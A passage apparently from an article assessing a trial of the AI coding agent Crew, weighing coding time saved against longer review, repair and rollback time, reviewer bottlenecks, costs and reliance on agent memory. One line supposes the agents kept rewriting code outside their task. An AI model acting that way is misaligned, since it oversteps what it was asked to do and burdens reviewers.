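Crew saved the developers no time overall in this trial. It cut the time they spent producing code from 25 hours to 6, but they spent the 19 hours saved on longer task descriptions (3 hours), reviews (12), repairs (2) and rollbacks (2). They would probably still remember the trial as a success, because coding took them far less time and much of Crew's work was ready when they arrived in the morning.

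The team accepted all ten changes from the usual method but only nine of Crew's, so each accepted change took 3.7 hours with the usual method and 4.1 hours with Crew. If Crew also used 2,500 credits, that would add $50 at the plan rate, which is small compared with the cost of 37 hours of engineers' time. Using a cheaper model to save $25 would be a mistake if it added even one hour of review.

The hours may also have moved from one person to another. Suppose two senior engineers do all the reviews. Their share has risen from 5 hours to 17, while the other developers have more free time. If changes were already waiting for the senior engineers, the team will deliver more slowly, even though its total hours haven't changed.

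The team can look for what made the reviews long. If the agents kept rewriting code outside the task, a line in the spec that forbids this may help. If the reviewers were reading 15 versions of the same upgrade, they could study the first two closely, then check most of the rest by running the acceptance tests and comparing them with those two. If review then took 10 hours instead of 17, the total would be 30 hours, or 3.3 hours for each of the nine accepted changes. That is about 10% better than the usual way but short of the 15% target.

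Reviewing less carefully would also bring the total down to 30 hours, until rollbacks raised it again. The team should therefore repeat the trial with new tasks and the same 30-day wait before it counts the improvement as real.

According to MeshClaw's developers, much of what Amazon's staff added to it would otherwise have stayed in a backlog. Using agents for a repair that nobody would have made by hand saves no time, so the team has to judge whether the repair is worth the hour somebody spends reviewing it. Often it isn't, and a developer who can start 50 such repairs in a morning can leave a colleague with a week of reviewing.

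A team can easily stop using Crew after a trial, but stopping is harder once the team depends on it. Kam uses Amazon's distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that a team can easily reverse, and "one-way doors", which are hard to reverse. For her own team, the design of an agent's memory is a one-way door because people come to rely on it. A team that adopts Crew would come to rely on its memory in the same way, so during the trial it should keep its important rules in the repository's own files, where another coding agent can read them, and use Crew's memory only for what the team could do without.
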